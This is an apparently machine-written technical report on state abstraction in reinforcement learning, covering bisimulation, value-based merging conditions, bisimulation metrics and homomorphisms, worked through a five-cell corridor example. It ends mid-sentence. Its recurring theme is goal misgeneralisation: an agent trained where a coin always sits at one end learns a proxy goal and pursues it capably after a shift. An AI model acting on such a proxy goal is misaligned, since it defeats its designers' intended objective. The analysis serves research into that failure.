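# State abstractions that merge states an intended reward would distinguish

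## Decision processes, merged states and the two rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by acting. It observes its situation, takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. There are usually far too many possible situations for the agent to learn about each one separately, so it treats many of them as the same. A state abstraction is a rule for grouping situations in this way. Whether a grouping does harm depends on the reward. For example, ignoring the clouds is fine for a hiker who only wants to reach camp, but not for one who wants to stay dry.

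An agent can also finish training with a goal that matches its designers' goal in every situation it has met but differs in others. Such a goal implies its own grouping of situations, which merges some that the designers would distinguish. Making this idea precise requires terms from the theory of state abstraction and from the study of goals that fail to carry over from training to deployment.

### The decision process

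The standard model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The draft textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) defines it by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ (at least 0 and below 1) and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. When this condition fails, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) notes that one can typically restore it by including the last few steps of history in the state. This makes the set of states larger. For a conversational agent, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the state can be the whole transcript so far.

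In a much smaller, invented example, a corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A robot starts in cell 3, and a coin lies in one of the two end cells. The state records the robot's cell and the coin's cell. The two actions, left and right, always move the robot one cell in the chosen direction. The move that takes the robot onto the coin earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. The run ends when the robot enters either end cell, whether or not the coin is there. To represent such an ending in a process that formally never stops, Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use a state that gives a reward of 0 and leads only to itself. The corridor then has six live states (the robot in cell 2, 3 or 4, the coin in cell 1 or 5) and one finished state. All figures given for this example below follow from the definitions by arithmetic.

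A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a coin is worth 1 if the robot reaches it on its first move, 0.9 on its second and 0.81 on its third. Discounting keeps the total finite (at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ if no single reward exceeds 1) and gives the agent a reason to take the shortest path to a goal.

A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. "Always go right" is a policy for the corridor. Agarwal and colleagues show that every process of this kind has a policy without randomness, dependent on the present state only, that does best from all starting states at once. The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total for an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and behaves as well as possible from then on. It satisfies an equation that ties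 each state to its successors:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')$$

Suppose the coin is in cell 5. Moving right from cell 4 gives an immediate reward of 1, so its value is 1. Moving right from cell 3 gives no reward but leads to cell 4, where the best value is 1, so its value is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Moving left from cell 3 leads to cell 2, which is two steps further from the coin than cell 4 and so has a best value of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The value of that move is $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$. An agent that has $Q^*$ needs no further planning because it can take the action with the larger value in each state.

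One more quantity matters for everything that concerns training, because an agent learns only from the states it meets. The discounted visitation distribution measures how much of an agent's time each state takes up. *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* (2021) gives it, for a policy $\pi$ and a starting distribution, as

$$d^{\pi}(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t = s)$$

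where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. These weights come close to plain visit counts, except that later visits count for less. If the coin always lies in cell 5 and the robot always goes right, the state with the robot in cell 3 has weight 0.1, the state with the robot in cell 4 has weight 0.09, and the finished state takes the remaining 0.81. All other states have weight zero, though not for the same reason. The coin never lies in cell 1 because the environment never puts it there. The robot never stands in cell 2 because its own policy never takes it there, and another policy would.

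### What merging saves

Walsh, Li and Littman define an abstraction in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* as a function $\phi$ from the original states to a set of abstract states. An abstraction merges two states when it maps them to the same abstract state, and a class is the set of all states that map to the same abstract state. In the corridor, let $\phi$ keep the robot's cell and drop the coin's. The six live states then fall into three classes of two. For example, one class contains the two states with the robot in cell 4, one with the coin in cell 5 and the other with the coin in cell 1.

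Merging states reduces the memory and experience an agent needs. The simplest learning agents store their estimate of $Q^*$ as a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Abel describes a wide hallway with an exit at the far end, in which an agent can move in four directions. Only the distance along the hallway affects how to reach the exit, so all positions at the same distance can share a class. If the hallway is 10 cells wide and 50 long, merging cuts the table from $10 \times 50 \times 4 = 2{,}000$ entries to $50 \times 4 = 200$. The agent also needs less experience, because it must try each action many times in each state before an entry is reliable, and with merged states, what it learns on one side of the hallway also applies on the other.

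Walsh and colleagues give an example in which merging states saves more as the problem grows. Their grid world has a colour and a counter, each with $d$ possible values, so the number of states grows with $d^2$. A merge that preserves $Q^*$ reduces this to growth with $d$. A more aggressive merge, which kept only the agent's horizontal coordinate, produced the smallest table, but standard planning on it gave a policy that was not optimal in the original world. The theory of abstraction consists largely of criteria for how far merging can go. The strictest common criterion, bisimulation, allows states to be merged only if each action gives them the same reward and the same probability of reaching each merged class.

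Merging also constrains behaviour. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) associates with each abstraction the set of policies that behave identically in all states of a class. With two actions per state, merging six live states into three classes reduces the number of deterministic policies from $2^6 = 64$ to $2^3 = 8$. None of the eight takes the robot to the coin wherever it lies, because the robot must turn left from cell 3 in one state and right in the other, and the two states share a class.

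A merged process needs its own reward, which can depend on the visitation distribution. *Scaling Marginalized Importance Sampling to High-Dimensional State-Spaces via State Abstraction* (2022) follows the usual construction, which averages the rewards of the states in a class and can weight each state by its share of the visits to that class. Suppose again that the coin always lies in cell 5. In the class for cell 4, the state with the coin on the right then has all the weight, and the averaged reward for a move right is 1. If the coin lay on either side equally often and the robot still always went right, the average would be 0.5. The paper considers only classes whose states all give the same reward, so the weights do not affect the average. The corridor with the coin does not meet this restriction, so its merged process depends on where the coin lay.

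Instead of storing such a table, agents built on large neural networks compute an internal representation from their input. This representation is their counterpart to $\phi$, and it can merge two states fully or nearly. Abel treats the plain grouping function as the simplest form of abstraction that can be analyzed and leaves richer representations to later work.

### Intended reward, proxy reward and shift

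The intended reward is the reward function that the designers want the agent to pursue in every state, including states that training never produces. A proxy reward agrees with it, exactly or nearly, on the states that the agent meets in training and differs from it elsewhere. In the corridor the intended reward pays 1 for a move onto the coin. Consider as proxy a reward that pays 1 for a move into cell 5, whatever lies there. As long as the coin lies in cell 5, no observation of states, actions and rewards can separate the two. The optimal action values separate them as soon as the coin lies in cell 1:

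| Robot | Coin | Intended reward: left | Intended reward: right | Proxy reward: left | Proxy reward: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cell 2 | cell 5 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| cell 3 | cell 5 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| cell 4 | cell 5 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |
| cell 2 | cell 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| cell 3 | cell 1 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| cell 4 | cell 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |

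In the two proxy columns, the lower three rows repeat the upper three. An agent that pursues the proxy therefore doesn't need to know where the coin is, and merging the states that differ only in the coin's place halves the table without reducing its proxy reward. In the intended columns, the preferred action in each of the three cells changes with the coin's place.

Moving the coin from one end to the other is a shift, meaning that the states that occur, or how often they occur, differ between training and use. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) describes distribution shift more generally as a difference between the procedures that produce the training and evaluation data. It gives an example from image recognition, where many photograph collections show the main subject in the middle of the frame, so a learning algorithm trained on them can learn to ignore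 the corners. The algorithm then merges pictures that differ only in their corners, which works until it is given pictures with a different composition. In reinforcement learning, the agent can also cause a shift, because a changed policy visits different states even in an unchanged environment.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) formalised goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and presented what they describe as its first empirical demonstrations. By their definition, it occurs when an agent collects little reward after a distribution shift because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a reward other than the one it was trained on. They call the training reward the intended objective and the other the behavioral objective. In their coin-collecting game, the coin was at the right-hand end of every training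 level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When they placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and went past enemies and obstacles to the end of the level.

The training signal in this game was correct because only the coin gave reward. Goal misgeneralisation therefore differs from the more familiar mistake of specifying the wrong reward. It also differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies without pursuing any particular goal.

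Langosco and colleagues supply a test for the word "appears" in the definition. They compare two explanations of the path the agent follows after the shift. The first assumes that the agent pursues some reward function, and averages the path's probability over the possible reward functions. The second averages it over arbitrary policies, which they call devices, with no goal attached. If the agent's paths are more probable on average under the first explanation, and the reward after the shift is low, the case counts as goal misgeneralisation. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate reward.

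The paths may fit more than one candidate reward. A robot that walks from cell 3 to cell 5 while the coin lies in cell 1 may be pursuing a reward for entering cell 5 or a reward for every step to the right. An observer who wants to know the robot's goal has to choose between them. The choice matters less for merging states, because neither reward depends on where the coin lies, so both permit the same merge.

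Langosco and colleagues name two prerequisites for the failure. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but diverge from it afterwards. Their second condition is looser than this report's definition of a proxy reward, which requires agreement on all training states, since a correlation can be imperfect. They stress that the two conditions are not sufficient. Whether an agent learns the proxy depends mostly on the inductive biases of the model and the training algorithm, which favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. A proxy may be favoured because it relies on simpler features.

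A state abstraction is one concrete form that such a bias can take. While an agent merges the two coin positions, it cannot follow any policy that depends on where the coin is, which is a greater loss than lacking a preference for the coin. Abel notes more generally that an agent cannot learn a good policy that its abstract states cannot represent. Yet if the coin stayed in cell 5 throughout training, the merge never reduced the agent's reward, and no reward it received gave it a reason to undo the merge. The questions are how training leads to a merge that suits the proxy reward but not the intended one, how the agent uses that merge once the states shift, and what could preserve the needed distinction.

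## Which states a given reward allows an agent to merge

An agent rewarded for entering cell 5 can ignore the coin, unlike one rewarded for reaching the coin. Research on state abstraction gives exact conditions for deciding what an agent can ignore. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) surveys the conditions earlier researchers had proposed and defines five general ones, ordered from finest (fewest merges) to coarsest (most merges).

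All five conditions allow two states to share a class only if some quantity is equal for both, and they differ in which quantity that is. In the formulas below, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are any two states of one class.

### Five conditions, from finest to coarsest

The finest is bisimulation, also known as model-irrelevance. Written as formulas, its two requirements are, for every action $a$ and every class $C$,

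$$r(s_1,a)=r(s_2,a)\quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid s_1,a)=\sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid s_2,a)$$

Merged states may have different successors, as long as each action leads to each class with the same total probability from all of them. An agent that sees only the classes can still predict the reward and the next class for any action. Bisimulation discards only details that never affect a reward, whatever the agent does. In a deterministic environment such as the corridor, two states are bisimilar exactly when every sequence of actions produces the same sequence of rewards from both.

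A looser condition compares long-run totals. Let $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the expected discounted total for an agent that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. Merged states must satisfy

$$Q^{\pi}(s_1,a)=Q^{\pi}(s_2,a)\quad\text{for every action } a \text{ and every policy } \pi$$

This abstraction preserves the value of every policy but not the timing of rewards. Suppose that, whatever the agent does, one state gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the run, while another gives no reward and leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. With $\gamma = 0.9$, both states have a value of 0.9 under every policy, so they can share a class. Bisimulation keeps them apart because their immediate rewards differ.

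Bisimilar states have equal values only under policies that act identically in merged states. The formula leaves out this restriction, and the ordering of the five conditions holds if "every policy" means every policy of that kind. For example, let (3,5) be the state with the robot in cell 3 and the coin in cell 5. Under the proxy reward, (3,5) and (3,1) are bisimilar. But if a policy goes right when the coin is in cell 5 and left when it is in cell 1, a first move to the right is worth 0.9 in (3,5) and 0 in (3,1), because in (3,1) the robot then turns round and walks to cell 1.

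Some later work uses a much weaker version. *Off-policy Evaluation with Deeply-abstracted States* (2024) studies how to estimate one policy's performance from data that another policy collected, and it requires equal values only for the policy being evaluated. For a robot that always goes right, both actions are worth 0 under the intended reward in (3,1) and in (4,1), so these two states could share a class even though their best possible values are 0.9 and 0.81.

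The next condition in the ordering considers only the best behaviour:

$$Q^{*}(s_1,a)=Q^{*}(s_2,a)\quad\text{for every action } a$$

Merging states with equal $Q^*$ preserves the value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards, but loses information about how much reward later mistakes would forfeit. Suppose two halls each lead to their own room whatever the agent does. In both rooms, the right-hand action gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. The left-hand action also ends the run, but gives 0 in the first room and 0.5 in the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, both halls have an optimal value of 0.9, so equal $Q^*$ permits merging them. An agent that always goes left would get 0 from the first hall and 0.45 from the second, so they cannot be merged if values must match under every policy.

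The two rooms themselves have different $Q^*$, since the left-hand action is worth 0 in one and 0.5 in the other. A still looser condition allows them to merge, because it requires only the same best action and the same value for it:

$$\arg\max_{a} Q^{*}(s_1,a)=\arg\max_{a} Q^{*}(s_2,a)\quad\text{and}\quad \max_{a} Q^{*}(s_1,a)=\max_{a} Q^{*}(s_2,a)$$

This discards the values of all the worse actions. The coarsest condition also discards the best value and requires only that the best actions match, $\pi^{*}(s_1)=\pi^{*}(s_2)$. With the coin in cell 5, the best move from cells 2, 3 and 4 is right, so the three states can form one class even though their values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

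The last three conditions keep different variables in the grid world of Walsh and colleagues, which has a colour and a counter. The agent can raise either one by an action that reduces its reward. The reduction is constant for the counter but grows with the current colour, so the value of raising the colour depends on the colour. Merging by equal $Q^*$ therefore had to keep the colour and both coordinates. Merging by equal best action and value kept only the two coordinates, so the merged problem is the same size however many colours there are. Merging by equal best action gave the smallest table, which kept only the horizontal coordinate.

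According to Abel, Li and colleagues proved that any merging that meets one of the five conditions also meets every coarser one. Most of the steps are immediate. For example, states with equal $Q^*$ have the same best action and the same best value. The step from all policies to the optimal one takes a short argument. One starts from any policy that acts identically in merged states and improves it by switching to the highest-value action in each state. Since merged states have equal values, the improved policy can also act identically in them. Repeating the improvement ends at an optimal policy, whose values are $Q^*$, so merged states also have equal $Q^*$.

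### Planning and Q-learning on merged states

A condition is useful if an agent that works only with the classes still ends up with a policy that is optimal in the original process. Walsh and colleagues, the same three researchers, restate the results for two ways of finding a policy. In planning, the agent knows the merged process and computes the best policy for it. In Q-learning, it doesn't know the process, but keeps a stored value for each class and action and adjusts it after every step. If action $a$ in state $s$ gave reward $r$ and led to $s'$, the stored value moves part of the way towards

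$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(\phi(s'),a')$$

where $\phi(s')$ is the class of the new state.

Planning gives an optimal policy under every condition except equal best action alone, where Li and colleagues found examples of suboptimal policies. Q-learning converges to an optimal policy under bisimulation, equal values for every policy, and equal $Q^*$. Under equal best action and value, its stored values may never settle unless the agent's behaviour stays fixed during learning, but the action with the highest stored value is optimal whether or not they settle. Under equal best action alone, Q-learning can settle on values that favour a suboptimal action.

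Merging states with equal $Q^*$ works well because averaging equal numbers changes nothing. For each action, the reward and the next value may differ between states in a class, but their sum is the same, so it doesn't matter how often each state contributes to the average. *Learning Manipulation Skills Via Hierarchical Spatial Attention* (2019) relies on this theorem for a task with pegs and disks. It proves that the learner's narrowed view of the scene merges only states with equal $Q^*$, so the optimal policy on that view is also optimal in the full task.

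In the two rooms above, the stored value for going left would be a weighted average of 0 and 0.5. The weights depend on how often the agent enters each room, which can change as the agent learns, so the values may not settle. But the average is always below 1, the value of going right, so the agent still chooses correctly.

Merging states that share only a best action can make an agent choose worse actions elsewhere. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can go left to a rich room for no reward or right to a poor room for a reward of 0.1. In both rooms, the best action is to go right, which ends the run and gives a reward of 1 in the rich room and 0.2 in the poor one. If the rooms are merged into one class with value $v$, the planner compares $0.9v$ for going left with $0.1 + 0.9v$ for going right, so it goes right whatever $v$ is. The agent's return is then $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2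 = 0.28$, when it could have been 0.9. Q-learning makes the same mistake because it uses the same stored value for both rooms.

The merged states could have represented the right policy here, which is to go left at the fork and right in either room. This clears up an apparent conflict in Abel's survey. His table lists zero value loss for merging by best action, where value loss is the gap between the optimal policy and the best policy the classes can represent. But he also quotes a theorem that such merges do not always preserve the optimal policy. Both are correct if the theorem is about the policy that planning finds. Walsh and colleagues accordingly add that methods that search among policies directly, without estimating values, may still work.

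### Finding the coarsest bisimulation

Many bisimulations exist for any process. Keeping every state separate is always one of them, and the interesting one is the coarsest, which merges as much as possible. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe how to find it by partition refinement, a method they credit to Givan, Dean and Greig:

1. Put all states into a single block.
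2. Split every block whose states differ, for some action, in their reward or in their probability of moving into some block.
3. Repeat the second step with the new blocks until nothing splits.

In the first round there is only one block, and every action leads into it with probability 1, so only rewards can cause a split. Later rounds carry the distinction backwards to states that lead to those already separated. The corridor has six live states and the finished state, written F below:

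| Round | Blocks under the intended reward | Blocks under the proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | all seven states | all seven states |
| 1 | (4,5); (2,1); the other five | (4,5) with (4,1); the other five |
| 2 | (4,5); (2,1); (3,5); (3,1); the other three | (4,5) with (4,1); (3,5) with (3,1); the other three |
| 3 | every state alone | (4,5) with (4,1); (3,5) with (3,1); (2,5) with (2,1); F |

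Under the intended reward, successive rounds separate the states in which the robot is one step from the coin, then two steps, then three. Under the proxy reward, the rounds separate states in the same way by the robot's distance from cell 5, and no round separates two states that differ only in the coin's location.

The method finds the coarsest bisimulation because it never separates states that some bisimulation groups together. At the start, the classes of every bisimulation lie inside the blocks. Two states in the same class have equal rewards and equal probabilities of reaching each class. As long as the classes lie inside the blocks, each block is made up of whole classes, so the two states also have equal probabilities of reaching each block, and the next round leaves them together. When the splitting stops, the blocks themselves form a bisimulation, and the classes of every other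 bisimulation lie inside them. The method must stop because each round that changes anything adds at least one block. Ferns and colleagues give its running time as proportional to the number of actions times the cube of the number of states.

That much computation is a problem if the number of states is enormous. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) adapts an older method for simplifying automata (abstract machines that move between states) so that it works on compact descriptions of a process, without listing every state. The algorithm accepts any starting partition of the states and finds its coarsest refinement with consistent transitions. For bisimulation, the natural starting partition groups the states by reward.

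The starting partition matters because transitions alone do not separate states. If all states begin in one block and every reward is zero, the method stops immediately with all of them merged. Ferns and colleagues give an example with four states, $s$, $t$, $u$ and $v$, and one action. If $v$ gives no reward, all four are bisimilar. If $v$ gives any reward, it forms its own class. Since $u$ never leads to $v$, it can share a class with $s$ or $t$ only if that state never leads to $v$ either. $s$ and $t$ can share a class only if they lead to $v$ with the same probability.

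### Bisimulation as a distance

The exactness of that last requirement is awkward. If $v$ pays a tiny reward, and $s$ and $t$ differ slightly in their chance of reaching it, merging them would do almost no harm, yet bisimulation forbids it. Ferns and colleagues point out that the probabilities in a model usually come from estimates, so small errors can make bisimilar states look different. They replace the yes-or-no question with a distance. After scaling rewards to lie between 0 and 1, they define

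$$d(s,s')=\max_{a}\Big(c_R\,\big|r(s,a)-r(s',a)\big|+c_T\,T_K(d)\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P(\cdot\mid s',a)\big)\Big)$$

The constants $c_R$ and $c_T$ weight rewards and transitions and add up to at most 1. Ferns and colleagues call $c_T=\gamma$ and $c_R=1-\gamma$ a natural choice. The term $T_K(d)$ is the Kantorovich distance between two probability distributions over states. One can picture each distribution as piles of earth on the states. If moving a unit of earth from state $x$ to state $y$ takes $d(x,y)$ units of work, $T_K(d)$ is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other. When each action has a single certain outcome, $T_K(d)$ is the distance between the two outcomes.

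The definition is circular because $d$ appears on both sides. Ferns and colleagues solve it by starting with a distance of 0 between all states and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. The distances can only grow, and they approach the smallest solution of the equation. After $n$ rounds the error is at most $c_T^n$, so with $c_T = 0.9$, 44 rounds bring the error below 0.01. In the limit, two states have distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar. The procedure is a graded version of partition refinement, and each round carries differences in reward one step further back.

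In the corridor, with $c_R = 0.1$ and $c_T = 0.9$, the distance between (3,5) and (3,1) is 0 under the proxy reward. Under the intended reward, moving right earns 1 more in one of (4,5) and (4,1) than in the other, so their distance is 0.1. The distance between (2,5) and (2,1) is also 0.1, because their rewards for moving left differ by 1. The states (3,5) and (3,1) are one step away from these pairs, so their distance is $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$. Both have an optimal value of 0.9, so comparing values alone would not distinguish them.

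A reward that mostly follows the proxy might give 0.99 for entering cell 5 and 0.01 for reaching the coin. Bisimulation separates all six live states under this reward, as it does under the intended one. The metric's distances between states that differ only in the coin's place are a hundred times smaller than under the intended reward, at 0.001 and 0.0009. The metric therefore reflects how much the reward depends on the coin, which bisimulation cannot do.

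Ferns and colleagues also propose a version that takes less computation. It finds the bisimulation classes first and then measures how much probability goes to different classes, ignoring how different those classes are. It gives (3,5) and (3,1) a distance of 0.9 under both the intended reward and the reward that gives only 0.01 for the coin, so it loses much of the information about how much the states differ.

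To merge states with such a metric, one chooses a tolerance and groups states that lie within it. However, a first state can be within the tolerance of a second, and the second within the tolerance of a third, while the first and third are too far apart. Most of the approximate conditions in Abel's survey have this problem, so there may be no single coarsest grouping. The distance also limits how much the optimal values of two states can differ, which leads to error bounds for approximate merging. Researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce such distances in their internal representations.

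### Merging after relabelling actions

With the coin in cell 5 and the robot in cell 4, the situation is a mirror image of the coin in cell 1 and the robot in cell 2. Bisimulation cannot use this, because it compares the same action in both states, and moving right earns 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, removes the restriction with homomorphisms, which are mappings from one decision process to a smaller one. A homomorphism assigns each state $s$ to a class $f(s)$ and also translates each action $a$ available in $s$ into an action $g_s(a)$ of the smaller process. It must satisfy

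$$r'(f(s),g_s(a))=r(s,a)\quad\text{and}\quad P'(C\mid f(s),g_s(a))=\sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid s,a)$$

where $r'$ and $P'$ are the reward and transitions of the smaller process and $C$ is any of its states. If the translation leaves all actions as they are, these are the conditions for bisimulation.

Ravindran's example is a grid that is symmetric about a diagonal, with the goal on that diagonal. Going east from a position A is equivalent to going north from its mirror image B, since both moves lead to equivalent positions one step closer to the goal. A and B can be merged into a single state of a smaller grid, and a solution to the smaller grid yields a solution to the full one. He also gives a process that a homomorphism can reduce but methods based on ordinary minimisation cannot reduce at all. He develops approximate homomorphisms for grids that are only roughly symmetric.

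In the corridor under the intended reward, the translated actions are "towards the coin" and "away from the coin". The state then only has to include the distance between robot and coin, so the six live states become three. Unlike merging the two coin positions outright, this doesn't prevent the agent from reaching the coin. The agent still uses the coin's position to translate "towards the coin" into left or right. A homomorphism moves this information from the merged state into the translation of actions.

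### The same states under different rewards

Each condition contains the reward, either directly, as in bisimulation, or through the values and optimal actions that follow from it. Changing the reward therefore changes the merges, even if the states, the actions and the transitions stay exactly as they were. For the corridor, the coarsest merging that each condition permits has the following numbers of classes for the six live states:

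| Condition | Intended reward | 0.99 for cell 5, 0.01 for the coin | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Equal values under every policy | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Equal $Q^*$ | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Equal best action and value | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Equal best action | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bisimulation after relabelling actions | 3 | 6 | 3 |

All the conditions allow the agent to drop the coin's position under the proxy reward, but none of the five conditions of Li and colleagues allows it under the intended reward. Even equal best action keeps the coin's position, and it keeps nothing else, since its two classes are "coin on the right" and "coin on the left". Relabelling gives three classes under both rewards, but the intended reward groups (4,5) with its mirror image (2,1), while the proxy reward groups it with (4,1).

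In the middle column, whether the agent keeps track of the coin depends on which condition it uses to merge states. A bonus of 0.01 never changes the best move, so an agent that merges by best action alone would put all six states together and lose track of the coin. The finer conditions preserve the coin's place because the reward depends on it, however slightly. How much an agent retains of a weakly rewarded feature therefore depends on what it has to predict as well as what it is rewarded for.

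The same dependence appears in larger problems. Ravindran describes blocks that each have a colour, a position and a label, with one abstraction that ignores the labels and another that ignores the colours. If the reward is for stacking the red blocks, the agent can safely ignore only the labels. If the reward is for moving block 7, it can safely ignore only the colours.

Walsh and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to reuse a merging in new tasks. Their General Abstraction Transfer Algorithm solves a sample of source tasks, applies one of the conditions to each, and lists the features that the resulting merges depend on. In the new task it keeps every feature that mattered in at least one source task. Their guarantees follow the same pattern as those for a single task and assume a large sample. They warn that with few source tasks, or with an unusual new one, the selected features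 may not be enough to find the optimal policy. If every source task had the coin in cell 5, the algorithm would not count the coin's position as relevant and would drop it from a new task with the coin in cell 1.

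## A proxy goal described as a set of merged states

The conditions for merging start from a reward and give a set of classes. Conversely, the classes and a record of the states that occurred in training give the reward that the agent can learn. If the classes omit the coin's position and the coin was always in cell 5 during training, that reward is the proxy reward. This result follows from an averaging formula that is standard in work on state abstraction, together with a short argument that connects the average to a proxy goal.

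### The reward an agent can learn from its classes

In this model, the environment produces a state $s$, the abstraction maps it to a class $\phi(s)$, and the agent receives only that class and a reward. Abel separates the abstraction from the learner so that he can study the abstraction without choosing a learning algorithm. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) point out in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that such an agent sees only part of its situation, so a policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily bad. They add that this worst case cannot arise if the merge is a bisimulation. Dropping the coin's position is a bisimulation under the proxy reward but not under the intended one.

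Suppose the agent takes action $a$ many times in class $c$ and writes down each reward. The environment pays $r(s,a)$, where $r$ is the intended reward and $s$ is whichever state of the class the agent happened to be in. The agent cannot sort these entries by state, so the most it can extract is their average. Let $d(s)$ be the weight of state $s$ in the training visits. The average tends to

$$\bar r(c,a)=\sum_{s\in c} w(s)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{with}\quad w(s)=\frac{d(s)}{\sum_{x\in c}d(x)}$$

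The class average $\bar r(c,a)$ is also the single number $g$ that best predicts the rewards of the class, in the sense that it minimizes the visit-weighted squared error $\sum_{s\in c} d(s)\,(r(s,a)-g)^2$. The derivative with respect to $g$ is zero when $\sum_{s\in c} d(s)\,(r(s,a)-g)=0$, and solving for $g$ gives $\bar r(c,a)$. Among all rewards that treat merged states alike, the class average is therefore the closest to the intended reward on the training states.

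The theory of planning with merged states does not specify the weights. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) requires only that they form a probability distribution within each class. When an agent learns, its experience determines the weights. Starre and colleagues define the weight of a state, for each action, as its share of the samples the agent collected in that class with that action. These weights equal the visit shares in the formula above, because an agent that sees only classes chooses each action at the same rate in every state of a class, and that rate cancels.

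A learner does not need to compute the average explicitly. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation*, proved that Q-learning on a fixed merge converges to the solution of a process with averaged rewards and transitions, weighting each state by its long-run share of visits to its class. They assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. They also note that the learned values depend on the policy the agent followed while learning, unlike those of a learner with a separate entry for every state.

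It remains to show that this average is the proxy reward. Let $\tilde r$ be a proxy reward that has the same value in all states of a class, as it must if the classes are a bisimulation for it, and that equals the intended reward in every state that occurred in training. For any class that the agent visited,

$$\bar r(c,a)=\sum_{s\in c}w(s)\,r(s,a)=\sum_{s\in c}w(s)\,\tilde r(s,a)=\tilde r(c,a)$$

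The middle step holds because the two rewards differ only in states whose weight is zero. The last step holds because $\tilde r$ is constant on the class and the weights add up to 1.

In the corridor, suppose the coin always lay in cell 5 and the robot sometimes tried both moves in each cell. The average for moving right from cell 4 is then 1, as before. Every other average is 0, including the one for moving left from cell 2, because cell 1 was always empty. These averages give the proxy reward, which is 1 for entering cell 5 and 0 otherwise. If the robot had never tried going left, it would have no data for moving left from cell 2, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

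If all six states are kept separate, each average is the intended reward of a single state. The same training data give averages for the three states with the coin in cell 5, but none for the three with the coin in cell 1, which never occurred. An agent without the merge therefore has no evidence about the reward for moving right from (4,1). An agent with the merge uses the data from (4,5) and wrongly learns that this reward is 1.

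A merge is compatible with more than one goal. A reward on six states and two actions has 12 entries, but if it treats merged states alike, only 6 can be set independently. A reward for every step to the right and a reward for entering cell 5 both meet this condition. The merged classes determine what the goal cannot depend on, and the training visits then determine which of the remaining rewards becomes the goal.

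### How far merged states can disagree

The within-class disagreement measures what the averaging hides. For a class $c$ it is the largest difference in intended reward between two of its states for the same action:

$$\Delta(c)=\max_{a}\,\max_{s_1,s_2\in c}\,\big|r(s_1,a)-r(s_2,a)\big|$$

In the corridor it is 1 for the class of cell 4, because moving right gives a reward of 1 in (4,5) and 0 in (4,1). It is also 1 for the class of cell 2, because the reward for moving left differs between its states. It is 0 for the class of cell 3, since no move from there reaches an end. The definition doesn't weight states by how often they are visited, so these values are the same wherever the coin was in training.

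The disagreement limits how wrong the class average can be in any single state. The error in state $s$ is $r(s,a)-\bar r(c,a)=\sum_{x\in c}w(x)\,\big(r(s,a)-r(x,a)\big)$. The term for $s$ itself is zero, and every other difference is at most $\Delta(c)$ in size, so

$$\big|r(s,a)-\bar r(c,a)\big|\le \big(1-w(s)\big)\,\Delta(c)$$

The error is small in a state that supplies most of the visits to its class, and it can equal the full disagreement only in a state that never occurred. In the corridor, when the coin was always in cell 5, the average for a move right from cell 4 is correct in (4,5) and off by 1 in (4,1), which never occurred.

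The average error over training, by contrast, can be zero however large the disagreement is. If a share $p$ of the visits to cell 4 had the coin on the left, the squared error for a move right averages $p(1-p)$. This is 0 at $p=0$, 0.0099 at $p=0.01$ and never more than 0.25. A designer who checked only how well the agent predicts its training rewards would see no error at $p=0$, even though the disagreement is 1 in two of the three classes.

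Starre and colleagues work with merges that put a cap on this disagreement and a second cap on how far merged states may differ in their probability of reaching each class. If both caps equal $\eta$ and there are $n$ classes, they quote a guarantee that the best policy for the merged process loses at most

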